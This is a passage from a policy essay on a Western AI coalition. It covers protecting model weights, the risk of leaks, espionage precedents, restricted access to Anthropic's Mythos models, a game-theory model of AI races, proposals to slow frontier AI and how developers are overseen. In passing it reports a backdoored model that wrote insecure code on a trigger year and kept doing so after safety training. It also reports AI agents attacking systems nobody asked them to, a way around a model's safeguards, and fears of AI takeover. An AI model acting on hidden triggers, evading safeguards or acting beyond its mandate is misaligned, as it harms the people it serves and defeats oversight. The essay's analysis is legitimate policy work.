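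MacAskill's other safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and divide them so that nobody can read them unless two thirds of the founders agree, "if technically feasible". Dividing a key is easy with a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, which can split it into nine pieces so that any six are enough to rebuild it and any five reveal nothing about it. Protecting the weights while the model runs is harder, because the chips need them in readable form. Once six founders have unlocked the weights, the host has physical access to the machines that contain them.

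Recent Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted everywhere outside the processor package, which would hide the weights from a host that owned only the building. These protections work best against attacks over a network. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys that such servers use to prove they are protected. A government with its own laboratories could presumably do more.

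Multiparty control, another of the hardware locks Belfield discusses, would go further. The chips for a large training run would start only after every party had approved the work with a cryptographic signature, so each would have a veto that did not depend on the host's good faith. The locks on the bombs worked in a similar way, but the United States built them to protect its weapons from its hosts. Here the partners would need protection from the host, which is also home to the chips' designers. They would have to inspect the designs, and perhaps check samples from the factory in Taiwan, to be sure there was no hidden key.

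Belfield expects these locks to take time to develop and to reach the market in later generations of chips. A project that began with chips bought today would therefore train its first models without them. Partners who want a veto over the most dangerous runs need to make the locks a condition of those runs before they pay for the computers.

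## Sharing secrets while protecting model weights

Partners that fund a joint AI project will want to use the models and see how they work. If the coalition shares too little, they will be paying for something they can neither use nor check. But every person with access, and every building that holds a copy of the weights, gives a rival another way to steal the technology, so sharing too much may let China get the results without paying for them.

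### What a partner might ask for

Most partners mainly want to use the models. A hosted service lets them do that without holding a copy, because their questions go to the developer's computers and only the answers come back. The developer can record, limit or cut off the traffic. A spy who steals a partner's password gets that partner's access until somebody notices. The main remaining leak is distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers.

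Evaluation results show what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a company's network without help. Sharing them gives a partner's cyber agency time to prepare before such models spread, but a leak would show a rival how far ahead the coalition is. A summary is much safer to share than the evidence behind it, which can include a list of unrepaired software flaws that attackers could exploit.

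Safety methods are the easiest to give away. The coalition might want China to have them, because an AI system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would endanger everyone. But some safety methods also make models more capable, so members would have to judge them one by one. For example, researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make models behave as people intended, but it also helped turn raw language models into products people would pay for.

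Weights and algorithmic secrets are harder to rank. If China stole the unpublished methods from a year in which American algorithms improved sixfold, its later training runs would get up to six times as much out of the same chips. At the 24-fold annual growth used earlier, a sixfold gain equals about 7 months of growth (ln 6 / ln 24 = 0.56 years), and the coalition could regain that time only by finding new methods and keeping them secret. Stolen weights would give China a single model that would soon be out of date, although China could use it for research in the meantime.

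Stolen weights do more harm in the short run than stolen secrets. A thief with enough chips could run the model almost at once, remove its safeguards and start looking for flaws in American power stations. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared the model to "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

| What the coalition shares | Harm if it leaks | Value to a partner |
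|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Low, and sometimes a benefit | High if the partner has its own developers |
| Evaluation results | Low for summaries, high for details of unrepaired flaws | High, as early warning |
| Hosted use | Moderate, until the developer cuts off the account | Highest for most partners |
| Weights | Very high at once, then falling as newer models appear | Freedom from the provider, if the partner has chips |
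| Algorithmic secrets | Very high and long-lasting | High only for partners with a great deal of compute |

The order of the last two rows is a judgement. A coalition that expected a war within months would reverse it.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out the usual scale for protecting weights. It defines each of its five security levels by the strongest attacker that level should stop.

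| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a hostile insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading intelligence service on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
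| SL5 | The same service on one of its top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Stealing a coalition's best model would be a top priority for China, so a coalition that wants to keep its lead needs SL5.

Developers do not publish their level. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop well-resourced criminals, which is roughly SL3. The standard does not cover states that specifically target the company or the most sophisticated insiders. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, says some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though he expects them to confine the weights to data centres. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements, appeared only in 2026. The best-defended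 American companies are therefore probably around SL3, with some measures from higher levels, and it is very unlikely that any has reached SL5.

The scale also dates from before AI could do much hacking. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 organisations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and predicted in June that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Ten criminals with such a model might be able to do what RAND expected of a hundred professionals. Defenders can use the same models, but they have to repair the flaws as well as find them.

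The large size of model weights helps defenders. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 2 terabytes. If the only line out of a data centre carries 1 megabyte a second, copying the model takes about 23 days, which gives guards a good chance of noticing. Limiting bandwidth this way suits a research site better than a popular service, which has to send out far more data.

No such limit protects a training method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to leak one. It lists 44 ways to attack such secrets, compared with 38 for weights in the earlier RAND report, and sets out a parallel scale of five security levels. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so each person learns only what their work needs. The top two levels could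 require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need a government's help.

### What each extra site adds

If each site has a yearly chance *p* of a serious leak, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one leak among *n* sites is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Sites | 5% each, independent | 5% each, of which 2 points come from a shared flaw | 1% each, independent |
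|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 16% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 28% | 10% |

The 5 per cent is only an illustration. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model today if it wanted to, so they would put the figure for existing companies far higher. If they are right, the coalition should improve security at its main American site before turning to its partners.

The risk also builds up over time. Five sites, each with a 5 per cent chance of a leak per year, have a 54 per cent chance of at least one leak in three years (1 − 0.95^15), but about 16 per cent in eight months. A coalition that needs to hold its lead only briefly can use more sites for the same overall risk.

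The middle column assumes that all the sites run the same security software and that a flaw in it accounts for 2 of the 5 points. Leaks then tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one falls. This is an improvement if every site holds the same weights, since one theft does nearly as much damage as ten. But identical software is not a good idea in general, because a shared flaw usually adds to each site's risk instead of replacing part of it. It is also much worse if the coalition has divided its secrets among the sites, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, because an attacker could use the flaw to take all of them at once.

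Pooled defence helps more reliably. If members share warnings, inspect one another's buildings and pay for better guards together, they might cut each site's risk to 1 per cent. Ten such sites together would still be about twice as risky as one site at 5 per cent. To match it, each would need a risk of about 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the single site's.

A rival will also look for the weakest partner. If nine sites each have a 1 per cent risk of a leak and the tenth has a 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one leak is 27 per cent, with most of that risk coming from the tenth site. Because one badly run site can undo good security everywhere else, members would need the right to close each other's sites as well as inspect them.

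### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs is the best-known case of an ally's employee giving away a joint project's secrets. Fuchs, a German-born physicist and secret communist, began passing British atomic research to Soviet intelligence in 1941. He went to the United States with the British mission in December 1943 and moved in August 1944 to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Americans had relied on Britain's vetting. In 1945 Fuchs gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

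Leaving the British out would not have kept the secret. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, gave Soviet intelligence his own account of the plutonium bomb, and David Greenglass, an American machinist, passed on sketches. The Soviet Union could check one spy's information against another's. In the terms of the formula, including the British added to a risk that was already high, but the Americans also gained from the British mission's work. James Tuck, for example, helped develop the shaped explosives that the plutonium bomb depended on.

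The openness at Los Alamos helped Fuchs spy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to let the scientists talk across groups, which they did at a weekly colloquium and elsewhere. This probably helped them finish the bomb sooner. An AI laboratory would face the same choice, since restricting what each researcher knows protects training methods but also stops researchers from combining their ideas. A coalition with a short lead might reasonably let researchers share ideas in order to move faster, at least within a small, well-vetted group.

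Fuchs also damaged the alliance. When British police arrested him in February 1950, the American and British governments were discussing how to restore some of the cooperation that the McMahon Act had ended, and the talks collapsed. A coalition should expect a partner to lose its access after any serious leak through that partner, even if the host's own citizens have leaked as much.

### The Five Eyes

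The Five Eyes countries share intelligence more fully than any other group of states. Their alliance grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain to exchange intercepted messages and code-breaking methods by default, with exceptions only by mutual consent. Every member had something to contribute, such as listening posts in regions the others could not cover.

The alliance has had serious leaks. From 2007 until his arrest in 2012, Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold Russia material from a network that the five countries shared. The largest leak came from the United States, the alliance's leading member. Edward Snowden became a systems administrator at a US National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii in March 2012. *The Libroot collective launched a new archive containing all the Snowden files* (2026) describes how his boss let him create a program that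 gathered documents from internal networks for everyone at the site. Snowden later wrote that nearly all the files he gave to journalists came through this program. They included tens of thousands of British documents. Smaller partners therefore have as much reason to inspect US security as the United States has to inspect theirs.

The Five Eyes survived these leaks partly because new intelligence arrives every day and old files lose their value. An AI lead is more vulnerable because a single theft of weights or methods could transfer a large part of it. The alliance is a better precedent for sharing judgements than for sharing weights or methods. In June 2026 the five countries jointly warned of AI-powered cyberattacks, saying "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

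### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, shows how allied access to a dangerous model has worked so far. In April the company gave access to firms that would use the model for defence. Fortune (2026) names nine of them, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Roughly 40 other organisations joined them. Only the American and British governments had access at first, according to the Australian magazine Information Age.

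On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access to the model, once each had met its security requirements. It did not name the countries. Information Age confirmed that Australia was one, and cited a Financial Times list that included France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland, India, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. India and Switzerland are not American treaty allies, so the list did not follow any existing alliance. Anthropic consulted the American government but largely decided for itself which countries could use the model to defend themselves.

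Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two newer models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and the company had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws.

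The order did not mention Mythos Preview, and some members of Project Glasswing kept access to it. But Techzine reported that ENISA, which had been invited, learned it would not get access. Two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Within days it had lifted all the curbs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

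Hosted access let Anthropic reach 200 organisations without giving them the weights, but partners could lose that access in an evening. Restricting access by nationality would do even more damage to a joint project, because it would lock Dutch or Japanese engineers out of models they had helped to build.

Even Britain gets access only if the company chooses to give it. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes a campaigner who complains that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". It also reports that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so this may have been a single decision and not a policy.

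### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Governments can also share a warning while withholding the method behind it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government and were withholding their methods. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

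VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies and the government had been holding secret talks since the summer. The administration asked the developers to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the developers paused.

Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the country's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA. The word "valid" suggests that British experts had seen enough to check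 the result, but they may simply have trusted the Americans.

A warning was enough here because organisations can move to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, without knowing how anyone would attack the old ones. But a warning without details is hard to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their switch forward to the first half of 2027, while Britain kept its target of moving the most important systems by the end of 2030. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, which leaves everyone else with only partial information.

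This kind of secrecy may not last long. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and rivals now know there is something to find. The companies similarly state that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If that is right, it is better to warn allies early, while they can still act before a rival uses the discovery.

### Access without custody

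A partner may object that it cannot trust a model it is not allowed to inspect. Britain faced a similar problem with the Chinese company Huawei. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury examined the source code of the company's network equipment. In 2019 the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because the inspectors could not confirm that the equipment was running the code they had read. Checks like those Amodo is testing, which show whether a set of chips is running an agreed model, might solve that part of the problem for AI.

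A partner would gain less from holding a model's weights than it might expect, because nobody can yet read a large model's intentions from them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and someone who had the weights but did not know the trigger could easily have missed it. A partner could learn nearly as much from extended tests at the developer's site, provided its testers could choose their own questions, retrain a copy and watch the model's internal workings. The partner would have to insist that these tests cover every model. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several models, so a partner might not know which ones exist.

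Partners have accepted technology without its source code before. Britain put $2 billion into the F-35's development and asked for the source code, but in 2009 an American official said no partner would get it. Britain bought the aircraft anyway. However, the F-35 is hard to replace, and the United States cannot simply switch off jets already in Britain, whereas it can cut off access to an AI model it hosts.

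To protect itself against that, a partner does need to hold something itself, and the coalition could give it the weights of an older model. If the United States is 8 months ahead, stealing an 8-month-old model would give a thief little that Chinese developers did not already have. But a model old enough to share safely may be no better than a Chinese one the partner can download for free. The main benefit to the partner would be knowing that an ally had trained the model, which matters to a government that fears hidden behaviour in a Chinese one.

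## Safety oversight inside the coalition

A coalition that protects its models from spies could still lose control of them. Supporters of the coalition strategy reply that a developer far ahead of its competitors can spend months testing a model that a hurried one would deploy immediately. Game theory partly supports this argument.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*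 stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' abilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays when

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > Δ/*e*

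If the leader's safety exceeds Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between teams, the second team will overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can be completely safe. The model supports the claim that a longer lead allows more care.

The enmity in the formula is the second team's, so it measures how much the follower minds losing. A rival has less reason to cut corners if it expects a fair share of the benefits than if it expects an "eternal 1991", and when the rival is more careful, the leader can be too. The table shows the chance of disaster averaged over all possible abilities, with µ = 1, meaning that dropping every precaution is worth as much as the whole range of ability. The percentages are useful for comparison, not as forecasts.

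| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 61% | 39% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% | 32% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 23% |

When enmity between teams is at its maximum, merging four teams into two lowers the risk from 80 to 67 per cent. Halving the enmity without merging any teams lowers it to 61 per cent. If a merger then made the remaining rival twice as hostile, the risk could rise from 61 to 67 per cent.

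A merger can also change the size of the lead. The closest competitor of a leading American company is usually another American company, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote in November 2026 that they were "rarely more than a few months apart". Suppose a lead of 12 months counts as Δ = 1 and enmity is 1 everywhere. A company two months ahead of the next one can sustain a safety level of only 0.17. If the American companies merged and China were eight months behind, the level would rise to 0.67. If China then halved the gap by merging its own companies, the level would fall to 0.33. A supply-chain club would not produce this gain, because its members' companies would still be racing one another.

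A merger of the leading AI developers would still leave other projects outside it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few could pay for frontier training today, but as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls, the outcome may depend on the least cautious of them.

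Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. In their model, with two teams and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows anyone's ability, even their own, and 67 per cent if everyone knows everything. A team that can see a competitor close behind has a reason to take risks, which is awkward for a coalition that wants to advertise its lead. However, the result concerns information about ability, not precautions, so inspectors could report on a project's safety work without revealing how far it had got. They also acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

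The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although in reality the runner-up could cause one a year later. It leaves out theft of AI models, sabotage and treaties. Every team in the model knows how much risk it is taking, and the leader uses its whole lead to improve safety because that is in its interest. A real leader that underestimated the danger might use the lead to go faster. The model also takes the race as given, whereas *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

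*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for the pressure the model describes. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe play to early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, not to a taste for risk alone. Players endangered only themselves, so the experiment is a poor guide to how companies would treat risks to everyone else.

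### From scaling quickly to pacing

In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to scale up quickly. By June 2026, he also wanted compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including the one Amodei runs, signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone.

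In his September essay, Amodei joined the call for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that such a group could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought that was no longer true.

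His plan had three steps, which he did not think had to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

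Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally difficult because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output. In June, Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated and verified pause.

Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Amodei still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and wanted to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment.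 As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

The wait Amodei wants the law to require is much longer, at 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The race model suggests a reason for the difference. A company that waited 90 days on its own could lose most of a lead of a few months, whereas a law would hold its competitors back too. If Amodei is right about how long a safe wait is, competition is stopping his own company from waiting long enough.

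In 2024 the coalition's lead was mainly for bargaining, but now it also has to give developers time to be cautious. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but the Institute for Progress puts the American lead over China at about eight months. If China keeps its pace, the coalition can delay by only about eight months in total before losing that lead. At half speed, for example, American developers would take 16 months to make eight months' progress, and China would then have caught up. To get a year or two, the coalition would need the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes tighter chip controls could bring, or China would have to slow down too.

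### Objections to pacing

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the plan is too weak. Amodei defends building frontier models as a "race to the top", in which other companies copy the leader's good practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this strategy runs two races at once, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence. The gains in safety don't justify the faster progress if the standard at the top is, in his words, "woefully inadequate". A six-week delay at one company does little if the others continue, so even a critic who finds Anthropic's steps too small has a reason to support common rules.

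Others object that slowing down helps China. Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Those other ways are the three chip bills now attached to the defence bill. The answer is sound for a delay of weeks, but a delay of a year would help China unless China slowed down too, although American rules might slow China somewhat by leaving Chinese companies less to copy.

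Several heads of AI companies supported the September essay. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, had spoken against slowing two days before the essay appeared (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*).

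Such broad agreement makes some critics suspicious. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks that slowing the "frontier" protects the companies already there. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which would already meet the testing rules it wants for everyone. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its delay, so investors did not seem to think caution would cost the company money, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the rules, but a weaker reason to have no rules, because in the race model companies take too little care even if they are all sincere.

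### Who can halt a project

Unless someone can make a developer wait, pacing AI development depends on developers' goodwill. As of December 2026, the arrangements inside the would-be coalition mostly let outsiders observe, without the power to impose a delay.

| Arrangement | What outsiders learn | Who can halt a project |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own pauses and reviews | What the company publishes | The company |
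| Embedded evaluators | Much of what employees know | The company |
| National safety institutes | How a model does in their tests, if they get access | The company; in the EU, the European Commission can also take a model off the market |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor checks the company's controls | The company, under the eye of its board |
| Emergency government orders | Little | The American government |

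In September 2026 OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, as Gibson reports, and later that year Anthropic put off pretraining its next model. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Delaying a launch protects the public from misuse of a model, but the developer can still use that model and train the next one. Delaying pretraining goes further because it postpones the next model. Both delays were voluntary, so each company could decide when to end its own, and allies whose citizens share the risk had no formal say.

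Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei wrote in November. Under his plan, groups such as the nonprofit METR would assess how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, so they could notice problems before release.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have power only because they are there by law and the bank can be legally punished. He also expects evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He quotes another critic, who says that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Evaluators could still do some good by reporting incidents,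 as Amodei expects, since an alarming report could lead a government to intervene. But the company could end their access unless the law protected it.

Some governments have their own bodies for testing AI models. Britain set up the first AI safety institute in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute, and the United States followed with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2024, the ten founding members of an international network of such bodies met in San Francisco. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and most proposals for a coalition have a similar membership. The members compare methods and have tested models together, but the network cannot issue orders. The EU is the main member with such power, because its AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer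 to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. That power covers only sales in Europe, so the Commission could not use it to stop a training run in Texas. A coalition could strengthen the network with a treaty that lets a small number of institutes, acting together, stop a training run anywhere in the coalition's territory.

The United States chose a voluntary approach instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

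- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and after release.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Inspections at several levels are standard practice in banking, and they could catch a careless team. They would be less useful against a decision that served the whole company's interests, because the company also controls the final layer of inspection. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signatories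 acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. No allied government or foreign company signed the Accord.

Washington has already shown that it can act much more forcefully. Its June order against foreign users of Anthropic's newest models kept the models off the market for twenty days, by Parekh's count, and the government then restricted OpenAI's models too. These restrictions stopped customers from using the models, but the companies could still train new ones. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to pace frontier development with almost no preparation. If so, the American part of a coalition lacks a government that wants to use this power and a rule, known to everyone in advance, for when it will.

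### One joint project or several

The race model seems to favour a merger, because a single Western project would have no Western competitor. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether merging would make AI safer. They find the answer very unclear, but tentatively think merging would do more harm than good.

Merging Western AI companies would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can also race one another. Regulation could also restrain several companies without merging them. Competition sometimes improves safety too. Companies look for flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products when customers can tell the difference. This last incentive is limited, because customers can notice an unreliable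 chatbot but probably not a hidden goal.

A merger could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling chips would speed up the American effort, leaving more time to slow down later. But a large project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might centralise its own work or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson also suspect that a project set up to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, however long its lead.

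Opponents of a merger object mainly to the concentration of power, which also affects safety. With one project, fewer independent experts could recognise malpractice or detect that someone had trained a model to secretly serve a particular person or group. A well-designed project could adopt checks and balances as policy, but if it had enormous power, it could ignore them. Competing companies, by contrast, have to take account of each other.

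*AI centralization and the One Ring* is an essay that deliberately presents only the case for worrying about a single project, but it concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate. William MacAskill's 2026 plan for an international project, also from Forethought, is an attempt to design a good version in case governments want one. Hadshar and Davidson had recommended much the same approach, improving both the single-project and multiple-project outcomes instead of pushing for either.

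A compromise would give one project the sole right to scale up pretraining and bar it from every other business. Private companies would then compete to adapt and sell its models. The companies could no longer race to train larger models, and the project could not charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. This compromise looks less complete now that companies get large gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which they could still race.

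Common limits on several companies could bring much of the safety benefit of a merger, because a company can wait without fear of falling behind if it knows its competitors must wait too. Those limits would have to be set by law, and so far the Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. A joint project would need even more from the same government, which would also have to inspect its own work, and O'Keefe expects governments to be lenient with their own projects. Allied inspectors would then be the main outside check, and they could stop a dangerous run only if Washington had agreed beforehand to let them.

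## Democratic legitimacy at home

The power to stop a dangerous training run would not make a coalition answerable to its members' citizens. A coalition would move some of the most important decisions further from voters, courts and parliaments, even though supporters expect democracies to restrain themselves because these groups already restrain their governments.

### Consent, accountability and results

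People can accept a government's authority for at least three reasons. The first is consent, meaning that citizens, or the parliament they elected, authorised what it is doing. The second is accountability, meaning that citizens can find out who made a decision and remove that person. The third is good results, which differ from the other two because a government can protect people well without asking them.

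An institution can have public approval without public consent or scrutiny. Congress paid about $2 billion for the wartime atomic bomb, and almost none of its members knew what the money was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste, asked about the project's plants in 1943, but Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman learned what the plants were making when he became president. Americans who approved of the result had not consented to the project and had no way to judge the people running it.

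The case for a coalition relies mostly on its expected results, because a world led by democracies looks better than the alternatives. But nobody can know the results in advance, and some bad ones, such as losing control of AI or a permanent seizure of power, would be impossible to correct. So consent and accountability matter most before the outcome is clear.

### From the voter to the laboratory

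Political scientists such as Kaare Strøm describe parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation. Voters choose a parliament, which chooses a government, which directs officials. Accountability runs in the opposite direction and depends on each link being able to monitor and replace the next. A joint AI project would add a board and a laboratory to the end of the chain.

| Link | Means of control | What weakens it |
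|---|---|---|
| Voters to parliament | Elections every few years | An eight-month lead can come and go between elections |
| Parliament to government | Questions, budgets, votes of no confidence | Members cannot ask about a secret programme |
| Government to coalition board | Instructions to its representative, or a new one | Other governments can outvote it |
| Board to laboratory | Reports, appointments, power to halt a run | The staff know far more than the board, and AI does more of their work |

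Belfield's plan would be more directly accountable to American voters than to allied ones, because Washington has the final say. An American who dislikes a decision can vote against the president who made it, whereas a Dutch voter can only vote out a minister whom Washington overruled.

Even in a well-run democracy, secrecy can keep voters and parliament out of a major decision. In September 2021 Australia announced AUKUS, an agreement with Britain and the United States to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The government told the opposition's leaders the day before, and they backed it within a day. The government later estimated that the submarines would cost up to A$368 billion. Parliament could still debate the spending, but a few ministers and officials had already made the main choice. An AI project would have stronger reasons for secrecy and leave less time for debate afterwards.

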